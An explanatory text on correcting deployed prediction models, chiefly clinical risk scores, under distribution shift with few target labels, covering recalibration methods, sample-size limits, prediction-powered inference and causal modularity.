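# Correcting deployed models under distribution shift with few labelled samples

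## What does it mean to correct a deployed model in a new environment?

A predictive model is usually trained on data from one place and then used in another. For example, a hospital fits a risk score to its own patients, and a second hospital adopts it. The predictions can go wrong where the two hospitals differ, and the second hospital may be able to check only a few dozen or a few hundred of them against patients' outcomes. Researchers call correcting a model with such data supervised domain adaptation, or transfer learning. They study it mainly in statistics and learning theory. Researchers in causal inference also hope that if only a few things have changed between the two settings, a small sample may be enough to relearn those parts of the model.

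*Predictors of 30-day hospitalization in patients with worsening heart failure* (van Maarschalkerwaart, Wierda et al., 2026), a Dutch study of about the usual size, fitted a logistic regression to 366 outpatients of one hospital, A. The model uses age, kidney function, sodium, haemoglobin and NT-proBNP (a blood marker that rises when the heart is under strain) to predict the risk of hospitalisation for heart failure within 30 days. The study then applied the model unchanged to 127 patients of a second hospital, B, 29 of whom were hospitalised. There, the predicted risks were too high, and the model was worse at distinguishing patients who were hospitalised from those who were not. Yet the outcome was almost equally common in both hospitals, at 24.0% in A and 22.8% in B.

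Hospital A is the source, the environment that supplied the training data. Hospital B is the target, the environment where the model will be used. The known outcomes of the 127 patients are the target labels, and n is their number. Distribution shift is any difference between the source and target joint distributions of inputs X and outcome Y, written Pₛ(X, Y) and Pₜ(X, Y). Adaptation is any change to the model that uses target data.

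Measuring a model's error starts with a loss, which is a penalty for each prediction. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) uses the squared loss, (f(x) − y)², where f(x) is the prediction and y is the outcome. The risk R(f) is the average loss over the target population, and the excess risk is R(f) minus the smallest risk that any model of the same kind reaches there. Suppose the true probability of the outcome is 30% for a certain type of patient in hospital B, and the model predicts 40%. The average squared loss for these patients is 0.3 × 0.7 + (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.22. Chance accounts for 0.21 of that, and no model with the same inputs can remove it. The remaining 0.01 is excess, the only part that a correction can reduce.

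### Three ways in which the data can shift

Under covariate shift the inputs change, so that Pₜ(X) differs from Pₛ(X), but the outcome depends on the inputs as before. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) gives the example of a model that uses age and diabetes status to predict cardiovascular events over ten years. The model is built in general practice and moved to a diabetes clinic, which sees far more diabetics, but a 60-year-old diabetic has the same risk in either place.

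Label shift occurs when the outcome becomes more or less common, so P(Y) changes, while P(X | Y) stays the same. Van Amsterdam gives the example of detecting stroke on brain scans, first in an ordinary hospital and then in a centre that receives referred stroke patients. Strokes look the same on scans at the centre but are more frequent there. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds then change by the same factor. If the frequency rises from 20% to 50%, the overall odds of the outcome go from 1:4 to 1:1, so each patient's odds quadruple. A scan that used to indicate a 20% risk now indicates a 50% risk.

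In conditional shift, the relationship between inputs and outcome, P(Y | X), changes in a way that a change in outcome frequency does not explain. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe an example from prostate cancer in *Against reflexive recalibration*. Research studies record family history for everyone, by protocol, while clinics tend to record it only when it is remarkable, such as an aggressive cancer in a close relative. A "yes" for family history therefore goes with a higher risk in clinic records than in study records.

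The names for these types of shift are not settled. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, call a change in P(Y | X) concept shift, while *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reserves "conditional shift" for a change in P(X | Y). Gardner and colleagues hold that nearly every real shift is an unknown mixture of all three types. The types are also hard to distinguish by looking at the model's outputs. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a new scanner can move the distribution of predicted scores in much the same way as a change in disease frequency.

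### Three kinds of damage

A new environment can damage a model's calibration, its ranking of patients, or the decisions based on its scores. A model is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a risk α, a fraction α have the outcome: E[Y | f(X) = α] = α. Ranking is separate from calibration and is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a random patient with the outcome receives a higher score than a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Decisions are damaged when staff treat everyone above a fixed threshold and the wrong people end up above it.

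The first two appear together in the Dutch study, where the AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.65 and the predicted risks were too high. Pure label shift cannot be the reason, since the outcome was about as common in B as in A. Pure covariate shift would have left a well-calibrated model calibrated. The remaining explanations are conditional shift, flaws that the model already had in hospital A, or chance. Chance is a serious candidate because, with 29 events among 127 patients, the usual approximation gives the AUC a standard error of about 0.06, so the drop is only about 1.3 standard errors. Van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues consider the cohort too small for a proper validation.

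Each kind of damage can also occur alone. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* describes a hospital where the model ranked children well, with an AUC of 0.784, but its probabilities were badly off. Changing the model's intercept from −32.888 to −34.201 largely corrected them. This change divides every child's predicted odds by about 3.7 without changing the ranking.

Conversely, a model's AUC can fall even when the model needs no correction. Van Amsterdam simulated a prognostic model in a general practice and a hospital. The average risk was one in three in both, but the hospital's patients were more alike. A perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated when it is moved to the hospital, but its AUC drops because fewer pairs of patients differ much in risk. Calculated from the simulation's settings, the drop is from about 0.65 to about 0.61. A routine audit would show this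 decline, but the excess risk is zero in both places, so there is nothing to correct. Van Amsterdam's reanalysis of a review of cardiovascular models gives some support for this. Changes in AUC between the original study and later ones varied about eight times as much for prognostic models, where covariate shift is expected, as for diagnostic models, where label shift is expected. However, only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic.

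Miscalibration can affect decisions. *Routine blood tests are associated with short term mortality* describes a model that ranked 5,738 emergency patients well but overestimated their risk of death. It put 477 of them in the red band, which covers risks above 25%. After recalibration, which adjusts a model's outputs with a few parameters, the red band held 169. Miscalibration may also leave decisions unchanged, since a patient given a risk of 30% or 40% is above a 25% threshold either way. A threshold can also fail when the probabilities are right. Suppose a clinic can treat a tenth of its patients and chose a 20% cut-off because it selected that many. In a sicker population, the same cut-off might select a third.

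### How much of the model to change

Corrections differ in how many numbers they estimate from the target labels. Those that estimate the fewest replace the log-odds of the prediction, logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), with a + b · logit p. Setting b = 1 and estimating only a shifts the log-odds of every prediction by the same amount. Estimating b as well also stretches or compresses the log-odds.

| What changes | Numbers to estimate | Can the ranking change? |
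|---|---|---|
| A shift of the output | 1 | No |
| A shift and a slope | 2 | No, as long as b is positive |
| One module, such as the conversion of one laboratory value | Often a few | Yes |
| The last layer of a neural network | 513, if the layer has 512 inputs and one output | Yes |
| Everything | 6 in the heart-failure model, millions in many image models | Yes |

In the Dutch study, hospital B has a calibration intercept of −0.53 and a slope of 0.81. Treated as one fitted line, these change a predicted 10% to 9%, 40% to 30% and 60% to 45%. The AUC would stay at 0.65. Improving it would require re-estimating all six coefficients from 29 events.

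The smallest correction, refitting the intercept, is sometimes not enough. Swaminathan and colleagues cite two dementia models that, after this correction, still underestimated risk for low-risk people and overestimated it for high-risk people, apparently because body mass index and cholesterol relate to dementia differently at different ages. With large corrections, a few labels leave most of the new parameters poorly determined. The most extreme option is to drop the source model and learn from the n target labels alone. Any method that uses source data has to beat this baseline, and doing worse than it is called negative transfer.

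### Mechanisms and the causal factorisation

Covariate, label and conditional shift describe a change only through X and Y. A structural causal model is more specific about where the change happened. It consists of one mechanism for each variable, a function that sets the variable from its direct causes and some noise. Take age A, a disease Y, the concentration M of a marker in the blood, and the reading R that the laboratory's analyser prints:

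- A = f₁(U₁)
- Y = f₂(A, U₂)
- M = f₃(A, Y, U₃)
- R = f₄(M, U₄)

The U's are noise terms and stand for every influence that the model leaves out. If they are independent of one another, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each mechanism:

P(A, Y, M, R) = P(A) · P(Y | A) · P(M | A, Y) · P(R | M)

This is the causal factorisation. It fails in this form when two variables share a hidden cause, because their noise terms are then dependent. The shift set is the set of variables whose mechanisms differ between source and target.

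*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) distinguishes several kinds of shift, including population shift (patients differ in age or habits), manifestation shift (the disease affects the body differently) and acquisition shift (the scanner or protocol differs). In the example, these would change P(A), P(M | A, Y) and P(R | M), respectively.

Suppose that hospital B's analyser reads 20% too high and nothing else differs. The shift set is {R}. For a model that predicts Y from A and R, this is a conditional shift, because a given reading now corresponds to a lower concentration and so to a different risk. Dividing each reading by 1.2 removes the error completely, and this correction has only one parameter. We can also factor the joint distribution of A, R and Y as P(A, R) · P(Y | A, R), which is equally valid mathematically, but then the new analyser changes both factors. Modularity is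 the assumption that real changes affect causal mechanisms one at a time.

Source data do not determine which factorisation is causal. *When few labeled target data suffice* (Ha and Chen, 2025) shows that a standard linear regression with Gaussian variables, in which X produces Y, has an exact counterpart in which Y produces X. The two models generate the same data within a single environment, and their data differ only when something in the system changes.

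### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Suppose none of the 127 labelled patients in hospital B is over 90. The risk for patients over 90 could be 10% or 60%, and the source data and target labels would be the same in either case. No calculation from these data can show which risk is correct, and a prediction that suits one case would be badly wrong in the other. Any prediction for these patients therefore relies on an assumption, such as that risk changes smoothly with age.

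Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved a strong form of this for a learner with any amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data, but no target labels. In one of their constructions, cases lie along a line. Source cases are at the odd multiples of a tiny step and all have the label 0. Target cases are at the even multiples, and all have the label 1 in one version and 0 in the other. Any classifier the learner returns has error rates on the two versions that add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time on one of them. The covariate shift assumption holds in both versions because no point occurs in both source and target, but it does not help. It is enough to assume both that the inputs are distributed similarly and that some single model in the class has a low error in both environments. Combining covariate shift with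 only one of these assumptions is not enough.

The same paper shows how re-weighting, a sensible method, can fail for this reason. Re-weighting gives more weight to source cases that resemble the target's inputs. In one of the paper's examples, it reduces the error from 1 to nearly 0. In another, with the same source data and target inputs but opposite target labels, it raises the error from 0 to nearly 1.

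A single target label would show which of these two examples applies, but a few labels are not enough in general. Suppose the target population contains 1,000 equally common types of patient, each of which either always or never has the outcome, and no rule connects one type to another. Then 127 labels reveal the outcome for at most 127 types. For the other 873, a guess is as likely to be wrong as right, so the error, averaged over all possible assignments of outcomes to types, is at least about 44%. Ha and Chen similarly argue that if the shift can be arbitrary, a limited number of target labels cannot generally guarantee a small excess risk, even with infinite source data and infinite unlabelled target data.

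*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) studies how many target labels a learner needs when it also has data from several source hospitals. It assumes that a single model has a small error in all the source hospitals, but nothing about how they relate to the target. In the worst case, target labels reduce the amount of source data needed by at most a constant factor until their number, n, is of the order of (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε². By then, there are enough target labels to learn from the target alone. Here ε is the extra error tolerated, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class of models can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier with five inputs, d = 6, and with ε and δ both at 0.05 the expression is about 3,600, before a constant factor, compared with the 127 labels at Hospital B.

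These are worst-case results, and real hospitals are not chosen by an adversary. Ben-David and colleagues consider it clear that adaptation often works in practice, and they attribute its success to some similarity between the environments. How much a few labels help depends on how many possibilities that similarity leaves open. If hospital B could differ from A only in how common the outcome is, there would be one unknown number, and 127 patients would be enough to estimate it with a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

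## What can a few labels fix without causal assumptions?

Hospital B first needs target labels to measure the model's error, and even this takes a fair number of them. The figures below are for a target population in which 35% of patients have the outcome and the risk model is well calibrated. The model's predicted log-odds have a standard deviation of 1 across these patients, which gives an AUC of about 0.74.

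| Check | n = 50 | n = 200 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for accuracy, if 80% of the checked yes-or-no predictions are right | 67% to 89% | 74% to 85% | 77% to 82% |
| Standard error of the AUC | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Standard error of the calibration slope | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The calibration slope is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too moderate. With 50 labels, a perfectly calibrated model can easily have an estimated slope of 0.5 or 1.5.

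The accuracy intervals use Wilson's formula, where p̂ is the observed proportion and z is 1.96:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The more familiar interval, p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), relies on the central limit theorem and is too narrow in small samples. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time at n = 100. If a model gets 20 out of 20 cases right, the familiar interval is the single point 100%, while Wilson's runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one.

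A calibration curve, which plots observed frequencies against predicted risks, needs even more data. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 validation studies of a covid-19 model that was perfectly calibrated by construction. Each study had 100 patients and about 43 events. The observed risks on the curves still ranged from about 0% to 30% for patients with a predicted risk below 5%, and from about 60% to 100% for a predicted risk of 90%.

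A common rule of thumb is to use at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. It goes back to *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies* (Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2005), which found that detecting a fall in AUC from 0.83 to 0.73 took 81 to 106 events. Hospital B has 29 events. Riley and colleagues treat such rules only as a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the predictions are spread. In one worked example, they aim for a 95% interval 0.3 wide for the calibration slope. Reaching that precision in the table's population would take about 1,260 labels.

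### Fitting and judging with the same labels

If hospital B corrects the model and then checks it on the same labels, the result will be too favourable. Refitting the intercept, for example, makes the average prediction equal to the observed frequency among the labelled patients, so the average will always look right on them, even if it is wrong for everyone else.

The size of this bias is easiest to see with the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Suppose we choose k parameters to minimise the log loss on n labels. In large samples, the fitted model's average loss on those labels is about k/(2n) lower than that of the best possible parameters, and its loss on new patients is about k/(2n) higher. The check is therefore too optimistic by about k/n. With six coefficients and 50 labels, that is 0.12, which is larger than the advantage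 of about 0.09 that the model in the table has over giving everyone the average risk.

Cross-validation avoids this by changing which labels are used for testing. The hospital divides its 50 patients into five groups of ten, fits the correction on four groups, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each group has been used once for testing. No patient is used to test a correction that their own label helped to fit. Each tested correction is fitted to only 40 labels, so the result slightly underestimates the performance of the final one, which uses all 50. Setting aside 25 patients for testing would be simpler but would leave only half the data for each task. With any of these methods, the number of labels still limits the precision of the check.

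A paired comparison, which tests two models on the same patients, gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. Some patients are hard for any model to predict, and pairing cancels this noise. Suppose the original model is right for 160 of 200 patients and the corrected one for 168, a gain of 4 percentage points. If the two results came from separate groups of 200, the 95% interval for the gain would be 4 ± 7.5 points. If they came from the same 200 patients, and the correction fixed ten errors and introduced two, the interval calculated from the individual differences would be 4 ± 3.3 points, which excludes zero. With 50 patients and the same proportions, it would be about 4 ± 6.7 points.

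### Using patients without labels

Hospital B has many more patients whose outcomes nobody has checked. Prediction-powered inference uses the model's predictions for these patients to sharpen an estimate. To estimate the average outcome, it adds two terms:

θ̂ = (average prediction over N unlabelled patients) + (average of Y − f over n labelled patients)

If the average prediction is 22% and the outcome is 13 points more frequent than predicted among the labelled patients, the estimate is 35%. The second term removes the model's bias, so the estimate is right on average however bad the model is, as long as the labelled patients are a random sample of the same population. The estimate's variance is Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n. With a poor model, Var(Y − f) can exceed Var(Y), and the estimate is then worse than a simple average of the labels. A refined version, PPI++, therefore multiplies the predictions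 by a weight λ estimated from the data.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that when N is large and λ is well chosen, the number of labels required falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes. For a classifier that is right for 90% of patients with the outcome and 90% of those without, at a prevalence of 35%, this fraction is 0.62, so 50 labels with the model's predictions give the same precision as about 130 without them. For the risk model in the table, the fraction is only about 0.17, so 50 labels are equivalent to 60. A model that predicts risk, rather than detecting a disease that is already visible, will usually be nearer the second case. The paper also shows that for a paired comparison, the reduction depends on the correlation between predicted and actual differences, which may be much higher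 or lower than the correlation for either measurement alone.

These savings assume that λ is known. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated that, for Gaussian data, PPI++ with λ estimated from the same few labels beats the simple average only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). If λ is instead estimated on each half of the labels and applied to the other half, the threshold rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2), which is 0.21 at n = 50 and 0.35 at n = 20. The risk model's correlation of about 0.41 exceeds both. By the same formula, however, the reduction in variance shrinks from 17% with λ known to about 12% at n = 50 and 4% at n = 20.

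Splitting the labels is still advisable, because the intervals are too narrow without it. On a protein dataset where predictions and labels had a correlation of 0.81, Mani and colleagues found that intervals computed without splitting contained the true value only 87% of the time at n = 20. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives practical limits for when a language model grades answers and humans check a sample. The squared correlation should be at least 0.4 for the method to be worthwhile, and below 0.2 the grader is too poor to use. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 labels.

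### Corrections that change only the output

**Prior correction.** Under label shift, if πₛ and πₜ are the prevalences in source and target, the corrected prediction is

logit pₜ = logit pₛ + (logit πₜ − logit πₛ)

Suppose prevalence rises from 20% to 35%. The term in brackets is −0.62 − (−1.39) = 0.77, so every patient's log-odds rise by 0.77. A prediction of 0.30 has log-odds of −0.85. Adding 0.77 gives −0.08, which is a corrected prediction of about 0.48.

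If hospital B has to estimate πₜ from n labels, the standard error of the shift is about 1/√(n·πₜ(1 − πₜ)), or 0.30 for 50 labels. The 95% interval for the shift is then 0.19 to 1.35, which gives a corrected prediction for this patient of between 34% and 62%. The range narrows to 41% to 55% with 200 labels and 45% to 51% with 1,000.

Label shift also allows an estimate of prevalence without any target labels. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without. If it flags 38% of hospital B's patients, the prevalence must be (0.38 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 35%. An alternative, the expectation-maximisation algorithm, starts with a guess at the prevalence, corrects every prediction to match, averages the corrected predictions to get the next guess, and repeats until the guesses settle. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) report in *Label Shift Estimation With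 Incremental Prior Update* that this algorithm has usually beaten the first method when combined with good calibration, but it needs a classifier whose probabilities are fully calibrated in the source.

Both methods fail without warning if the assumption is wrong. If hospital B's scanner causes the classifier to flag 20% of healthy patients instead of 10%, the same 38% flag rate corresponds to a true prevalence of 26%, but the calculation still gives 35%. Fifty labels would often be too few to reveal the difference.

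**Intercept update.** This correction also adds one number to the log-odds, but chooses it so that the average prediction matches the observed frequency in the target labels. Under label shift it agrees with the prior correction, apart from sampling error. Otherwise the two can differ widely. *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. A model for death after brain injury was developed in trials where 24% of patients died and applied to a survey where 34% died. A prior correction would have raised the log-odds by roughly 0.5, but the intercept needed no change (the estimate was −0.01) because the survey patients were sicker in ways the model already took into account. A model for indolent prostate cancer was moved from clinical patients, 20% of whom had indolent cancer, to men found by screening, 49% of whom did.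 The change in prevalence implies a shift of about 1.4, but the intercept had to rise by 2.58. A hospital that has outcomes for individual patients should therefore compare them with the model's predictions as well as calculating the prevalence.

**Intercept and slope.** Platt scaling, which clinical researchers call logistic recalibration, estimates both the intercept a and the slope b in a + b·logit p. A model that overfitted its source data usually needs a slope below 1. In the brain-injury example, b was 1.25, so the model had overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones.

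**Temperature scaling** divides the network's score for each class by the same number, T, before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes, this is a slope of 1/T and no intercept. At T = 2, a prediction of 90% becomes 75%, while a prediction of 50% stays at 50%. Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence but not the change in prevalence in the example above, which moves a 50% prediction to 68%.

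**Isotonic regression.** This method fits a curve that never falls as the predicted risk rises, without assuming a formula for it. Take six patients in order of predicted risk, with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The outcome falls from 1 to 0 after the second patient, so the algorithm pools patients two to four and gives each a risk of 1/3. The fitted risks are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1. Isotonic regression can follow a curve that a straight line misses, but with few labels each step is an average of very few patients. The ends are especially unreliable. In this example, the predicted risk of zero comes from one patient without the outcome.

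### Why recalibration cannot repair the ranking

If g is a strictly increasing function, replacing f with g(f) leaves every pair of patients in the same order, so the AUC does not change. Prior correction, an intercept update, Platt scaling with a positive slope and two-class temperature scaling all apply such a function. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may change the AUC slightly, but it never reverses a pair. Because Platt scaling cannot change the AUC, *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (2026), a study of a hospital network in Tennessee, judges its recalibrated models by how far the calibration intercept is from 0 and the calibration slope from 1.

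A similar argument applies to the loss. Write η for a patient's true risk given all the inputs. The excess squared loss of a model f splits into two parts:

E[(f − η)²] = E[(f − E[η | f])²] + E[(η − E[η | f])²]

The first part is miscalibration, which an ideal output correction removes. The second part comes from patients who have the same score but different risks, and no function of the score can separate them.

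With the analyser that reads 20% too high, two patients could both have a predicted risk of 40%, one mainly because of age and the other mainly because of a high reading. If their true risks are 38% and 28%, the average excess loss is 0.0074. The best recalibration gives both patients 33%, which reduces the excess loss to 0.0025. Dividing the readings by 1.2 would eliminate the excess loss, but the hospital would have to know that the analyser was at fault.

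### The price of each extra parameter

Refitting the coefficients can improve the ranking, at a price that grows with their number. Consider a linear regression with d coefficients, learned from n target labels alone, where the noise has variance σ². The least-squares estimate β̂ has the covariance matrix σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, in which X is the table of inputs. The excess risk is the average of (xᵀ(β̂ − β))² over new patients x. With Σ = E[xxᵀ], this equals σ²·tr(Σ(XᵀX)⁻¹). Since XᵀX is close to nΣ in large samples, the excess risk is about

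σ²·d/n

This is the target-only rate, the baseline for every method that also uses source data. It halves when the number of labels doubles. For mean-zero Gaussian inputs and no intercept, the exact value is σ²·d/(n − d − 1), which grows without limit as n falls towards d + 1. For logistic regression with log loss, the large-sample value is d/(2n), or about 0.024 with six coefficients and hospital B's 127 labels.

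Any correction has two costs: the error it leaves in place and the error from estimating its parameters. Suppose the shift of 0.77 in log-odds accounts for 0.05 of the model's excess log loss, and changes in individual coefficients account for another 0.01. The expected excess after each correction is then:

| Correction | n = 50 | n = 200 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
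| Intercept (1 parameter) | 0.020 | 0.0125 | 0.0105 |
| All coefficients (6 parameters) | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.003 |

With 50 labels, refitting all the parameters adds as much error as it removes. A full refit starts to do better than updating only the intercept at about 250 labels, where the extra 0.01 of error it removes equals the error added by estimating five more parameters. If the coefficients had changed less, it would need more labels to do so.

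By the same calculation, even an intercept update lowers the expected loss only when the shift δ is larger than the standard error of its estimate. Leaving a small shift uncorrected adds about ½wδ² to the expected loss, where w is the average of p(1 − p), and estimating it from n labels adds 1/(2n). With 50 labels, the update helps when the shift is more than about 0.30.

### Which update wins in clinical data

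In *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004) tested these choices for predicting deaths within 30 days of a heart attack. They updated a model developed on 3,339 patients, using samples from a trial of 40,830. The samples ranged from 200 patients with 14 deaths to 10,000 patients with 700 deaths. They tested each version on other patients from the trial. Simple recalibration was preferable to more extensive revision. They advise re-estimating coefficients only with relatively large samples, and then with shrinkage, which pulls the new coefficients back towards their recalibrated values.

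The prostate cancer example gives an idea of what "relatively large" means. Vergouwe and colleagues had 278 screened men, 136 of them with indolent cancer, which gave almost 20 events for each of the seven coefficients they refitted. Even so, after correction for optimism, the refitted model had a calibration slope of 0.86 and explained 21% of the variation in outcomes, less than the 25% explained by the model with only a new intercept. Refitting on the first 100 men reduced the slope to 0.76.

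To choose between updates, Vergouwe and colleagues propose a closed testing procedure. It compares the fully refitted model with simpler versions in a fixed order, which limits the risk of a false alarm from repeated testing:

1. Test the refitted model against the original. If it does not fit significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, test it against the model with a new intercept. If it does not fit significantly better, adopt the new intercept.
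3. Otherwise, test it against the model with a new intercept and slope. If it does not fit significantly better, adopt that model, and if it does, adopt the refitted one.

In the prostate example, the first test was highly significant (χ² = 326 with 8 degrees of freedom). The second was not (χ² = 7.3 with 7 degrees of freedom, p = 0.40), so the procedure updated only the intercept. When Vergouwe and colleagues drew smaller samples from the same data, the procedure nearly always made the same choice. For the brain-injury model, it mostly chose the original or the recalibrated model in small samples and full refitting as the sample approached 822 patients. For a model of serious bacterial infection in feverish children, it kept the original in 65% of the smaller samples and refitted in 30%, but chose refitting with all 2,019 children. With the larger samples, refitting these two models raised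 the AUC only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.85 in one case and from 0.76 to 0.77 in the other.

Simulations in the same paper measured the harm of refitting too early. With five events per coefficient, the average squared error of the coefficients in the prostate example was 8.0 after refitting and 1.0 with the closed test. With 20 events per coefficient, the errors were 0.58 and 0.1. But these simulations were designed to count false alarms, so the starting model was already correct, which favours a procedure that tends to leave the model unchanged. False alarms occurred in 5% to 8% of runs.

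The procedure can also miss useful updates when there are very few labels. Its first test checks for a change in any coefficient, which makes a change in the intercept alone harder to detect. For a model with seven coefficients, 50 labels and the shift of 0.77 from the example above, the usual large-sample approximation gives this test about a 40% chance of detecting the shift, compared with about 74% for a direct test of the intercept. Even the direct test requires an estimated shift of about two standard errors, although updating reduces error on average once the true shift exceeds one standard error. A hospital with good reason to expect a different baseline risk would do better to update the intercept without testing first.

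Later work has mostly studied models that hospitals update repeatedly. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (2021) found that closed testing led to fewer updates than recalibrating or refitting on a fixed schedule. In the simulations of *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (2023), new cohorts were often too small to fit a new model. The paper describes Bayesian updating as well suited to small samples, because it starts from the old coefficients and changes them only as much as the new data justify. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes a model for kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation that researchers monitored for six years. With one retraining and two recalibrations, the model stayed better calibrated than the original version,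 which came to overestimate the risk.

Under current sample-size guidance, fully refitting a model takes far more than a few dozen labels. In an example from *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* (2025), a model uses three predictors to predict foot ulcers in people with diabetes, 5.9% of whom develop an ulcer. The standard criteria require at least 453 patients, about 27 of them with an ulcer. These criteria are meant to ensure stable predictions for the population as a whole, and precise risk estimates for individuals may require more patients.

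### Calibration under shift in image classification

Output corrections are even more attractive for image classifiers, which have millions of parameters. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared such corrections in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, using eight tasks that included chest X-rays from a different hospital, mammograms from different scanners and wildlife photographs from new locations. They trained 420 models with five training methods and tested ten ways of correcting the outputs, including temperature scaling and isotonic regression. All the corrections used labelled source data but no labelled target data, so the results show what is possible at n = 0.

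The most effective addition was a set of texture photographs unrelated to the task, which the researchers mixed into the source data used for calibration and labelled as equally likely to belong to every class. About one texture image for every ten source images worked well. For single models, corrections fitted this way gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks. Once the textures were included, the type of correction made no significant difference, and plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a newer method designed for shifted data. However, calibration on the source data often got worse. This is probably because fitting with textures lowers the model's confidence everywhere, which helps where the model is overconfident and does harm where it was already calibrated.

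Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever correction followed. Averaging the predictions of three models also helped, but with averaging, adding textures often made calibration worse. Among models without any output correction, those trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation, which penalise overconfidence, had the lowest calibration error under shift on seven of the eight tasks.

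The main measure in this study, the expected calibration error, would be of little use to a hospital with 50 labels. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. In a small sample, chance alone produces large gaps. If we apply the same idea to the risk model from the start of this section, using ten equal bins, the error would be about 0.16 with 50 labels and 0.03 with 1,000, even if the model were perfectly calibrated. The hospital would do better to use its labels to fit the temperature, since they show how far confidence should fall in the target, which texture images cannot. Temperature scaling would still not change any predicted class, so it could not recover lost accuracy.

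## What do modularity and autonomy assume?

If hospital B corrects its analyser error by dividing each reading by 1.2, it assumes that the rest of the chain from disease to reading is the same as in hospital A. Economists were discussing such assumptions by the 1930s because they wanted to know which economic laws would still hold after a policy change.

### From economic laws to causal mechanisms

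The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch called a relation autonomous if it stays the same when other things change. Trygve Haavelmo, who took the idea from Frisch, used a car to explain it in 1944. On a flat, dry road, a driver can measure very accurately how the car's top speed depends on the position of the pedal. That is enough for driving on that road, but a change in any part of the car can break the relation. The laws of friction are autonomous because they hold whatever happens to the car's parts.

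Haavelmo treated autonomy as a matter of degree. The more kinds of change a relation would survive, the more autonomous it is. A relation derived by combining others is never more autonomous than the ones it came from. He also distinguished autonomy from persistence. A fragile relation can persist for decades if nothing disturbs it, so a long record of stability is weak evidence of autonomy. He thought finding autonomous relations took factual knowledge and intuition, and could not be reduced to mathematics.

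A discussion in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* separates two meanings of "autonomous". For Frisch, an autonomous feature, such as a parameter, stays constant when other things change. For the economist Tjalling Koopmans, an equation is autonomous if we can move it from one model to another. Hospital B needs autonomy in both senses, because it needs parts of the old model that still hold and a way to combine them with new parts.

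Herbert Simon connected autonomy with the direction of causation. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) describes his criterion as saying that the true causal order is the one that stays invariant under the right sort of intervention. The paper's example is the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. P(altitude) differs between the countries, but P(temperature | altitude) should be nearly the same because the same physics produces it. If we instead factor the data into P(temperature) and P(altitude | temperature), both factors differ between the countries.

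Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, defined intervention as an operation on equations. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) explain in *External Validity* that the intervention do(X = x₀) replaces the equation for X in a structural causal model with the constant x₀ and leaves every other equation unchanged. A new analyser is a milder intervention of the same kind because it replaces the function f₄ in R = f₄(M, U₄) with another function.

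The principle of independent causal mechanisms generalises this. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* describes a system as composed of autonomous modules that "do not inform or influence each other". "Do not influence" means that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. "Do not inform" is a further claim, that knowing one mechanism tells us nothing about another. For example, the distribution of ages among a hospital's patients would tell us nothing about how risk depends on age.

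Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe a probabilistic version of this assumption in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*. Each hospital draws one parameter for the distribution of its inputs and, independently, another for the mechanism that produces the outcome. For yes-or-no variables whose order does not matter, this description holds exactly when past patients' outcomes do not help to predict the next patient's input once we know the past inputs. We can check this condition against data, at least in principle.

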